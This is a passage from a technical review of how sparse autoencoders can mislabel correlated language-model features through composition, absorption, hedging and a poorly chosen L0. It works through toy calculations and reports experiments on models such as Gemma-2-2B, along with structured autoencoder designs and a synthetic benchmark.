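One reply to the experiment was that this was not a failure, because the autoencoder's training data contained nothing to show that the original directions were the intended ones. This is clearly right when a and b are equal, since every input then lies along a single diagonal. When a and b vary independently, the activations fill a square, and either set of directions can reconstruct almost every point with two active latents, so the number of active latents favours neither set. The ℓ1 penalty slightly favours the diagonals.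 For a point with a ≥ b, the ℓ1 norm is a + b with the true directions and √2 a with the diagonals. Averaged over the square, these norms are 1 and 0.94.

As with the mixtures in the previous section, the true directions have an advantage only when a colour or a shape appears alone, because the ℓ1 norm for the diagonals is then √2 times as large. By the same calculation, the true directions have the lower average penalty once about 22% of inputs contain only one feature. In the experiment, more autoencoders found the true directions when 50% or 75% of inputs contained only one feature, but some runs failed even at 75%, and no choice of learning rate or penalty reliably prevented this. The objective favours the true directions at 75%, so these failures probably come from the optimisation.

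Two colours and two shapes happen to give as many combinations as features, four of each. Five colours and three shapes give 8 features but 15 combinations, so an autoencoder with 8 latents cannot give each combination its own latent. An autoencoder with 15 latents can, and each input then needs only one active latent instead of two.

Shi and colleagues describe a possible sign of composition in GPT-2. Researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of an autoencoder for GPT-2. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four active latents for each. The researchers took this as evidence that the original latents combine several concepts. But the test used only decoder weights, so it does not show that GPT-2 itself represents those concepts separately.

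### A general latent that falls silent

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows with a short calculation why a sparsity penalty encourages it.

Let w₁ and w₂ be orthogonal unit-length directions for dog and poodle, both with value 1 when active. Dog appears without poodle with probability p₁₀ and together with poodle with probability p₁₁, while poodle never appears without dog. Consider an autoencoder with two latents, a ReLU and no biases, whose encoder directions u and decoder directions D depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

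u₁ = w₁ − δw₂, u₂ = w₂

D₁ = w₁, D₂ = w₂ + δw₁

At δ = 0, both latents match their features. If only dog is active, then h = w₁, the latents are (1, 0) for every δ, and the decoder returns w₁. If both features are active, the latents are (1 − δ, 1), and the decoder still returns w₁ + w₂, by the identity of Peng and colleagues with λ = −δ. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ, but the average ℓ1 norm of the latents is

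p₁₀ + (2 − δ)p₁₁

which is lower than at δ = 0 by δp₁₁. At δ = 1, the dog latent is silent on every poodle, and the poodle latent's decoder direction contains both features. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the dog latent would see nothing but dogs and would not notice that the poodles were missing.

If the dog feature is active on 10% of inputs and the poodle feature on 2%, the average ℓ1 norm falls from 0.12 to 0.10. The average number of active latents falls by the same amount, but only at δ = 1, when the dog latent stops firing on poodles altogether.

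The two directions are orthogonal and the layer has enough dimensions for both, so absorption does not require superposition. It would occur even in a layer with a separate neuron for each feature.

Many autoencoders constrain their decoder directions to unit length, a constraint that D₂ violates. Rescaling D₂ to satisfy it increases the value of the poodle latent to √(1 + δ²). When both features are active, the ℓ1 norm then falls from 2 to √2, as with the composite direction in ℓ1 recovery, rather than to 1. Absorption therefore still lowers the penalty. Shi and colleagues point out that the calculation compares only members of this family, so it doesn't prove that the best dictionary overall absorbs.

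Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the autoencoders recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the autoencoders learned the absorbing solution for that pair but still recovered the other two features.

Less regular data led to partial absorption, where the parent's latent activates more weakly. In one test, the parent's value varied around 1. Its latent had a value of only 0.22 when parent and child both had value 1, and it did not activate when the parent's value dropped to 0.75. In another test, the child appeared without its parent in 5% of cases. The parent's latent then had a value of 0.67 when the child was present and 1 when the child was absent, so even an imperfect hierarchy can cause some absorption.

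Capping the number of active latents instead of penalising them does not prevent absorption. A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps only the largest latent values in each batch of inputs, so an average of K latents are active per input. Chanin and colleagues trained one with K = 2 on 12 features, of which 2.14 were active on average, and it showed clear absorption. If the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is active, an average of 1.9 active latents per input is enough to reconstruct every input exactly. But K was slightly below the true average number of active features, which can itself cause errors, so this test does not isolate absorption.

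### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of words. As a reference, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the model's activations. They examined autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

In layer 3, one latent detected words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S latent normally would.

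Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's score for the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the average score of the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe direction from the "short" latent's decoder direction before zeroing the latent. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on first-letter information carried by this latent.

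They measured the absorption rate in other autoencoders as follows.

1. Find the latents that detect a letter. Include an additional latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, as when uppercase and lowercase letters have separate latents.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
3. Estimate how setting each active latent to zero would affect the model's answer.
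4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Mean rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

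The measured rates are less certain than the existence of absorption. The researchers chose the three thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that other values within fairly wide ranges work about as well. Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of false positives. The method also misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It stops working at about layer 18, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. All the measurements come from a single spelling task, so 0.35 does not estimate absorption for features in general.

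### Too few latents for correlated features

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for two features with orthogonal unit-length directions, each with value 1 when active. Let the latent fire with value 1 exactly when feature 1 is active. The autoencoder then has only two possible outputs: its decoder bias c when the latent is silent, and D₁ + c when it fires. To minimise squared error, each output must equal the average activation over the inputs that produce it. Subtracting one average from the other gives

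D₁ = w₁ + (q₁ − q₀)w₂

where q₁ is the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is, and q₀ is the probability that it is active when feature 1 is not. The bias is c = q₀w₂. Any correlation between the features therefore mixes the direction of feature 2 into the latent for feature 1.

| Relation | q₁ | q₀ | Best decoder direction | Best bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | w₁ | 0.2w₂ |
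| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | w₁ + 0.2w₂ | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | w₁ + 0.1w₂ | 0.1w₂ |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | w₁ − 0.1w₂ | 0.2w₂ |

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-latent autoencoders on all four cases, with feature 1 active on 25% of inputs, and found the same pattern. For independent features, the latent learned w₁ alone, and the bias was 0.2w₂. In the hierarchy, the latent also had a w₂ component, about a quarter as large as its w₁ component, in both the encoder and the decoder. When the features were negatively correlated, the w₂ component was negative.

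For the positively correlated features, the result depended on the ℓ1 penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001 the latent mixed the two directions, and with 0.1 it learned only w₁. By the calculation above, mixing lowers the squared error here by less than 2%, so a strong penalty can easily outweigh the benefit. A positive component of w₂ in the encoder also makes the latent fire on inputs that contain only feature 2, which raises the penalty. Increasing the penalty did not prevent hedging in the hierarchy, where such inputs don't occur, or with negatively correlated features, where the component of w₂ is negative and never makes the latent fire more often.

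As a control, the researchers trained autoencoders with two latents on the positively and negatively correlated features. These autoencoders recovered both features, even with a penalty of 0.001, which confirms that the missing latent had caused the mixing.

Autoencoders for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be widespread. They tested this by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and training it further, alongside a copy without them. If an old latent had been hedging, the new latent for the missing feature should take over part of the old latent's decoder direction. They therefore compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' decoder directions, and subtracted the result for random directions. They used the decoder because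 absorption changes the encoder of the parent feature's latent but not its decoder.

On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 latents and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. In a separate case, a single added latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. Among the existing latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links, lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. This fits the expected relation between a general feature and a more specific one.

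The comparison with random directions may overstate hedging. New latents learn directions in which the activations vary, and further training may also move the old latents mostly within the same space. The old latents could then overlap more with the new latents than with random directions, even without hedging. The style-sheet example is more convincing because it links a particular change to a plausible relation between features.

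### Too few or too many active latents

An autoencoder with a latent for every feature can still mix correlated features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another. When the correlations were negative, so were the added components.

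The reason is similar to that for hedging. If the cap is too low, the autoencoder has to leave some active features out of its reconstruction. Suppose the missing part contains feature 0 more often when feature 1 is active than when it is not. Adding a small amount ε of w₀ to the decoder direction for feature 1, and adjusting the bias, then lowers the squared error in proportion to ε and raises it only in proportion to ε², so a small enough ε always reduces the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true average, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error, so training moves away from it.

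A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true feature directions, even though all of the trained autoencoder's latents mixed features together. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and below an L0 of 11 such a plot would make the correct dictionary look worse than the wrong one.

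At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many latents remained correct. When the L0 allows more active latents than there are active features, the correct dictionary can reconstruct every input, but so can others that use the extra latents. The objective then doesn't favor the correct dictionary. The mixing caused by a high L0 was easier to reverse during training. An autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 still learned the right features, while one that started at 2 kept many of its mixtures.

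Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose detecting a wrong L0 from the decoder alone. If latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions become more similar, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions should be lowest at the correct L0. In the toy model, the minimum was at 11. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used only a few latents performed best near the same L0 across more than 100 tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most commonly used ones are too sparse.

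The method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. For Gemma-2-2B, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. The method also assumes that the true directions are nearly orthogonal. If a layer stores correlated features along similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoders did, the correct dictionary will have a higher average similarity, and the minimum may not indicate the best L0.

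There may also be no single L0 that is best for every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. In the first-letter tests, latents for rare letters such as Z worked best in the sparsest autoencoders, while latents for some other letters worked best at an L0 of 30 to 50. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, may partly avoid this problem. In the toy model, they stayed near the correct L0 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

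Another disadvantage of low L0 in autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty is that the penalty needed to reach it shrinks the active values. Chaudhry and colleagues found that it shrank them by about 25% at an L0 of about 22.

### What more latents can fix

| Error | What encourages it | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Sparsity penalty | Probably worse, because more combinations can have their own latents |
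| Absorption | Sparsity penalty or cap | Worse |
| Hedging | Squared error with too few latents | Better, and cured in toy models with a latent for every feature |
| L0 too low | Squared error when too few latents may be active | No cure, since it occurs even with a latent for every feature |
| L0 too high | Freedom to use extra latents | No cure, since it occurs even with a latent for every feature |

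An autoencoder produces hedging errors if it has one latent for dog and poodle, and absorption errors if it has two. Making an autoencoder narrower to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. *Feature Hedging* distinguishes the two errors by which weights they change. Hedging adds the same mixture to a latent's encoder and decoder, whereas absorption changes the encoder of the parent's latent and the decoder of the child's. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides synthetic data with adjustable correlations and hierarchies for studying both errors.

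Adding latents can also lower the training loss without recovering more features. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the data came from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7.

Nor do extra latents help if the sparsity penalty makes them too expensive to use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family of related features, such as kinds of fruit. Each active child contributes v + αrᵢ to the activation, where v is a direction shared by the family, rᵢ is the child's own direction, and all these directions are orthogonal with unit length. Suppose k children are active and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Separate latents for the children reconstruct the input exactly at a total cost of λk. A single latent for v costs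 λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 with two active children to about 0.28 with ten, so sharing becomes favorable at lower penalties when more children are active together. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the children have no latents of their own, whereas in the dog example the parent's latent fails to activate.

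The formula compares only these two options, but a real dictionary can contain latents for both the family and its members. When Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data, the switch occurred close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. They also tested Pythia-160M with families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured whether the decoder directions matched the parent more closely than its children. Across families not used to develop the measure, the results followed the predicted ordering, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. These autoencoders capped the number of active latents instead of using a penalty λ, so the experiment tests the predicted ordering of families but not the threshold.

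## Measured co-occurrence in real activations

Composition, absorption and hedging depend on how features are correlated, but nobody can observe a language model's features directly. Researchers have instead measured which latents fire together, how their directions are arranged, and how activations depend on earlier tokens. We can compare each result with what independent features would produce.

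### How often latents fire together

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of autoencoder latents fired on the same token. They used autoencoders with 768 to 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT2-Small, and Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If latents i and j were independent, they would fire together on a share p(i)p(j) of tokens, where p(i) is the share on which latent i fires. The observed rates varied more than this predicts. Many pairs fired together much less often than predicted, and some fired together more often. The paper plots this gap but doesn't summarize it as a single number. It concludes that most latents are independent while a small fraction form clusters.

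With 49,152 latents and about 30 active per token, the average latent fires on about 0.06% of tokens. If two such latents were independent, they would fire together less than once on average in two million tokens, the sample size used for GPT2-Small. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that they exclude each other.

Latents fired together less often in wider autoencoders. Some of this decline would happen even if latents were independent. If the number of active latents stays at 30 while the width doubles, each latent fires half as often and each pair a quarter as often. But pairs that fired together more often than they would if independent also became less common, which Clarke and colleagues find reassuring for interpreting latents one at a time. They also raise the less reassuring possibility of composition, where one latent for "red circle" replaces separate latents for "red" and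 "circle".

To find clusters, they used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. For a child latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, always together with a parent that fires on 10%, the similarity is only 0.01. Like φ, Jaccard similarity therefore misses the most specific features in a hierarchy.

One cluster of latents in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. It has one latent for "some of" and another for "all of", and both fire on phrases with meanings in between. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. The relative values of the two latents therefore carry information that neither gives alone.

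### Nearby directions for shared topics

If features were independent and their directions random, latents that fire together would be no closer in direction than other pairs. Li, Michaud and colleagues (*The Geometry of Concepts*, 2024) tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. Across 50,000 documents, they counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same 256-token block. They clustered the latents twice, once by the φ coefficient of their co-occurrence and once by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

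The two clusterings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did when the labels were shuffled. A classifier could also predict a latent's co-occurrence cluster from its decoder direction, 74 standard deviations better than from random directions. With the number of clusters set to two, one cluster contained latents for code and mathematics and the other contained latents for English text.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relation. With 16,000 latents, even a weak tendency can be many standard deviations from zero. Because the blocks are long, the test also mostly detects shared topics. Two independent latents of average frequency would both fire on a given token about 6 times in a million, but both would fire in a given block 22% of the time. Because "Monday" and "Tuesday" appear in the same documents, their latents could be strongly associated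 by this measure without ever firing on the same token.

### Right angles in a hierarchy

Li and colleagues also summarise work by Park and co-authors, who found that language models represent hierarchically related concepts at right angles and categories as polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. Independent features could show similar geometry. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are typically close to a right angle, with an inner product of about 0.016, and any set of orthogonal directions of equal length forms the corners of a regular polytope. Evidence for a hierarchy therefore needs a comparison with unrelated concepts.

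Whether the parent and child directions are orthogonal also depends on which vector we call the child's direction. Suppose dog has direction w₁ and poodle has an orthogonal direction w₂ of the same length. We can use the identity of Peng and colleagues to take w₁ + w₂ as the poodle direction instead, and its cosine similarity with the dog direction is 0.71.

### Dependence from one token to the next

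Autoencoder training treats the activation at each token as a separate example, so shuffling the activations would not change the total loss. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that latents at different tokens are independent and that the number of active latents has the same distribution everywhere in a text.

Measurements in two language models contradict the assumptions that activations are independent across tokens and that their statistics do not change with position. The activations at the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the activation at the current token. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe the activations at a given position, rose steadily through the text. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change with position.

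Some of the 80% comes from sources other than dependence between tokens. In a layer of width 4,096, any 500 linearly independent vectors would explain about 12% of the variance of a random vector. They would explain more if all activations lay mostly in the same few directions, even if successive tokens were independent. This makes the comparison with artificial data important, and Lubana and colleagues found much more structure in the real activations than in the artificial data.

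The rising dimension is a problem for autoencoders with a fixed number of active latents, because a number that is right early in a text may be too low later. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the number of active latents is no larger than the local dimension of the data, an accurate autoencoder must switch between different sets of latents even for nearby activations.

Dependence between tokens also makes co-firing counts less reliable. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on 0.1% of two million tokens. If each fires independently from token to token, they should fire together on about two tokens. If they fire in runs of 100 tokens, one chance overlap between runs can produce dozens of joint firings. A significance test should therefore resample whole documents instead of individual tokens.

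### Days and months on a circle

Engels and co-authors found that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in order around circles. Clarke and colleagues found the same circle of days in a cluster of eight latents in layer 0 of GPT2-Small. Seven of the latents each fired on one day, and the eighth fired alongside them when the token had no space before the day's name.

Independent features would give seven directions in no particular order. The order must come from the latents' decoder directions or from small differences in their values. Which latent fires can't determine it, because seven latents that never fire together are all equally far apart if their values are equal.

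One explanation is that the day is a single two-dimensional feature whose value is a point on a circle. Another is that each day or month has its own feature, and correlations give neighbours similar directions, as with the months in the word autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues. These correlations must come from longer stretches of text, because a single token can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday".

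An intervention could help decide between the two. Suppose we move an activation to the point halfway between Wednesday and Friday. If the days lie on a circle, the closest day to that point is Thursday, so the model should become more likely to answer "Thursday". If the seven days have orthogonal directions, the halfway point has no Thursday component. Correlated features with similar directions for neighbouring days would give a result in between. Another test would be to remove the plane of the circle. If the feature is purely two-dimensional, no information about the day would remain.

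Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, carried out a similar intervention on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They moved activations gradually from one day's average position to the next day's, and the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the arrangement affects the model's output, but it does not favour either explanation, because both predict a gradual change from Wednesday to Thursday. A layer could also combine the two, with a plane for the order of the week and a separate component for each day.

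### Grouping latents by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a continuous property such as temperature or colour.

- In capture, a few latents span the whole range of activations and fire together throughout it.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own small region, so the latents exclude each other.
- In dilution, many redundant latents cover overlapping regions, so some pairs fire together and others exclude each other.

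Five types of autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B showed mostly dilution, where reconstructing a property accurately took many more latents than the property had dimensions. When the property was the calendar year, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others indicated the decade.

They then tested which measures could group latents that represent the same property. They took the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperature, and compared all nine using five measures. The probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the three groups clearly, as did the couplings of an Ising model. Decoder cosine similarity and the ordinary correlation between latent values did not. The result for decoder similarity makes sense, because two latents that together span a plane can be orthogonal.

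The test is very small, with nine latents and only nine pairs that belong together. Its result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, since a weak tendency among 16,000 latents can be beyond doubt and still be useless for grouping particular ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also seems to conflict with the result, because it found that decoder similarity agreed well with activation similarity. But it compared latents from two different autoencoders for GPT-2, to find latents in one that closely resemble latents in the other.

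### The Ising model when the number of active latents is fixed

The Ising model, which comes from physics, records each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a pattern is proportional to

exp( Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ ), with the second sum over all pairs

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j affect each other. If every pattern has a positive probability, Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when i and j are independent given all the other latents. Two latents that are correlated only because both follow a third can therefore have zero coupling. A strong coupling need not mean that two latents represent parts of the same property, because separate properties can also co-occur directly.

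A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on every input, so any pattern with a different number of active latents has probability zero. If we know the states of all but two latents, and k − 1 of the known latents are active, exactly one of the remaining two must be active. So no two latents can be independent given the others.

The couplings are not unique either. With c latents, the sum of all the sᵢ is always S = 2k − c, and for any numbers aᵢ,

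Σ (aᵢ + aⱼ)sᵢsⱼ = S Σ aᵢsᵢ − Σ aᵢ, with the first sum over all pairs

We can therefore add aᵢ + aⱼ to every coupling Jᵢⱼ and cancel the effect by adjusting the hᵢ. This can change a coupling's sign, so the sign depends on which of the equivalent fits the regularisation selects. This affects Bhalla and colleagues' method, which uses the signs to distinguish capture from shattering. Comparisons such as J₁₂ + J₃₄ − J₁₃ − J₂₄ don't change, so we can still use them to find groups of latents. In their synthetic tests with TopK autoencoders, the couplings recovered the known groups, most clearly with k between about 8 and 16.

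The search in Llama-3.1-8B used a BatchTopK autoencoder, which fixes only the average number of active latents, so the problem is milder. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

### How absorption distorts measured correlations

Using an autoencoder's latents to measure feature correlations is circular, because those correlations affect which latents the autoencoder learns. Absorption shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the dog feature is active on 10% of inputs and the poodle feature on 2%, always together with dog. The table shows what we would measure if the dog latent did not activate on some or all of the poodle inputs.

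| Poodles on which the dog latent is silent | Chance that the dog latent fires when the poodle latent does | φ between the latents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.43 |
| 35% | 65% | 0.27 |
| All | 0% | −0.04 |

The middle row uses about the highest mean absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues found for first letters. In the last row, one feature always implies the other, but their latents fire together slightly less often than chance, as would the "short" latent and the latent for words that begin with S. Some of the pairs that Clarke and colleagues found firing together less often than chance may therefore be a parent and its child.

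Composition can also hide how the underlying features are related. In the earlier example with two colours and two shapes, colour and shape are independent, but latents for the four combinations never fire together, so φ between any two of them is −0.33.

Other effects make correlations look stronger than they are. In GPT2-Small, Clarke and colleagues found separate latents for different uses of "how". Several fired on phrases such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, although a writer usually intends only one. Redundant latents for a single property also fire together, although only one feature is present. Co-firing is therefore not a reliable lower bound on the correlation between features.

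### Labels and probes

Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing two properties in advance, labelling a collection of texts and counting how often both are present. Absorption cannot affect this count, but the count describes the text and does not show that the network represents either property.

A supervised probe can find related latents that co-firing misses. Clarke and colleagues trained one to detect the words "one" to "ten" in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B. The latent closest to the probe's direction responded most strongly to "one" but rarely fired with the other number latents. The cluster they had found from co-firing covered only "two" to "ten". They suspect absorption, but they could not tell whether the cause lay in the autoencoder or in the model.

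Measuring co-occurrence by counting how often two probes fire together introduces errors. If two properties usually occur together in the training examples, a probe for one may rely on the other, which exaggerates their correlation. Random mistakes make the correlation look weaker. Suppose two properties are each present on 1% of tokens, with a φ of 0.5, and each probe detects 95% of true cases but also fires on 1% of other tokens. If the probes' mistakes are independent, φ between the probes is only 0.23. Measuring co-occurrence from the labels is therefore better, with probes used only to check that the network represents the properties and trained on examples that include each property without the other.

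## Autoencoders with structure built in, tested on known features

Researchers who expect features to form groups or hierarchies can build that structure into an autoencoder. Nobody can check directly whether this makes the latents more accurate on real activations, so researchers also generate activations from features they have chosen and compare the latents with those features.

### Ways to build in structure

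| Design | Assumed structure | What changes | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested prefixes (Matryoshka) | A few general features explain much of the activation by themselves | The loss adds the reconstruction error of smaller dictionaries | Absorption and composition |
| Parent and child latents | A child is active only when its parent is | A gate in the encoder, or a tree penalty | Absorption |
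| Group latents | Some latents are active together | The penalty uses the length of each group | Breaking up a feature that fills a plane |
| Penalty across time | Features stay active over several tokens | The penalty includes changes between tokens | Latents that fall silent partway through a passage |
| Matching pursuit | The encoder can find features one at a time | The encoder subtracts each latent before choosing the next | Interference between similar directions |

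The tests on known features below include only Matryoshka autoencoders and matching pursuit. For the other three designs, small calculations show what to expect.

A parent gate prevents complete absorption by setting the poodle latent to zero whenever the dog latent is zero. But the ℓ1 norm still falls as the dog latent shrinks, so training can reduce the dog latent to almost zero on poodles. The tree penalty from classical sparse coding weakens this incentive. On an input with both features, absorption lowers the ℓ1 norm from 2 to 1, but the tree penalty only from 2.41 to 2.

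A group penalty depends only on the length of the vector formed by a group's values, so rotating the directions within the group doesn't change it. In the earlier experiment with colours and shapes, the ℓ1 norm slightly favoured the diagonal directions, whereas a group penalty would treat both pairs of directions alike. The autoencoder could then find the plane but not the true directions in it. A group penalty therefore suits a feature such as the days of the week, arranged in a circle, where no direction in the plane is special.

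A penalty across time can add λₜ|zᵢ(t) − zᵢ(t−1)| for every latent and token. Suppose a dog feature is active for three tokens and a poodle feature for the middle one, all with value 1. With the correct latents, the values sum to 4 and the changes sum to 4. If absorption turns off the dog latent on the poodle token, the values sum to 3 but the changes sum to 6. Absorption therefore raises the total penalty once λₜ exceeds half the ℓ1 coefficient. For features that last a single token, however, the penalty across time encourages absorption. If "short" stands between words that start with other letters, turning off the "starts with S" latent lowers the sum of values from 2 to 1 and the sum of changes from 4 to 2.

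### Nested prefixes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another. They choose increasing sizes n₁ < n₂ < …, the last of which is the full number of latents, and minimise

Σ ‖h − D₁:ₙ z₁:ₙ − c‖², with the sum over all the chosen sizes n

where D₁:ₙ and z₁:ₙ contain only the first n latents. The first n₁ latents must reconstruct h as well as they can without help from the others, so they tend to learn features that are useful on many inputs.

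The earlier calculation for dogs and poodles shows why this reduces absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the dog latent, and both levels have an ℓ1 penalty with coefficient λ. On a poodle, an absorbing dog latent has value 1 − δ, which leaves the inner dictionary with a squared error of 1 + δ². Absorption adds δ² to the inner error and lowers the penalty by λδ at each level, so the total loss within this family of solutions is lowest at δ = λ. With λ = 0.1, the dog latent keeps 90% of its value on poodles, whereas the ordinary objective would set it to zero.

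But the inner dictionary is also a very narrow autoencoder, and Chanin and colleagues found in their study of hedging that Matryoshka training trades one error for the other. Suppose that dogs appear on 10% of inputs and poodles on 2%, and that the dog latent has value 1 on every dog. Minimising the inner level's error alone gives the decoder direction w₁ + 0.2w₂, because one dog in five is a poodle. Minimising the full dictionary's error alone gives w₁, and minimising the sum of the two errors gives w₁ + 0.11w₂.

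Cutting the inner level's weight to a quarter reduces the poodle component to about 0.05 but raises the best δ from 0.1 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues likewise report that adjusting the levels' weights improves the latents without removing either error.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka autoencoder on a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Its parent latents stayed active when a child feature was active, while an ordinary autoencoder's parent latents stopped activating. The Matryoshka autoencoder's decoder directions also closely matched the true ones, with small amounts of other features mixed in.

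A similar difference appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact alongside the specific ones.

### Choosing latents one at a time

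Matching pursuit has no separate encoder weights. It finds the decoder direction that has the largest inner product with h, subtracts the projection onto that direction, and repeats the search on the remainder for k rounds. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced this encoder for SAEs and tested it on hierarchical data with code adapted from the Matryoshka experiments.

Subtraction helps when feature directions are similar. Suppose two directions have an inner product of 0.5 and h = 2w₁. A single pass gives readouts of 2 and 1, so it needs a threshold to reject the second feature. Matching pursuit selects the first feature and subtracts 2w₁, which leaves a residual of zero. But it fails on the composite direction discussed earlier, as ℓ1 recovery does, because it selects that direction first and then stops.

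### A benchmark with hierarchical features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to compare such designs at a larger scale. The standard version has 16,384 features with nearly random directions in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at a time. The features include 10,880 that are arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and its value then scales with the parent's. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time. Feature frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%.

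Each autoencoder has 4,096 latents, enough for at most a quarter of the features to have their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on 200 million samples each, with L0 values from 15 to 45, and used two main measures of recovery.

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the directions match as well as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarities. Random decoder directions would score only about 0.15.
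- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its own.

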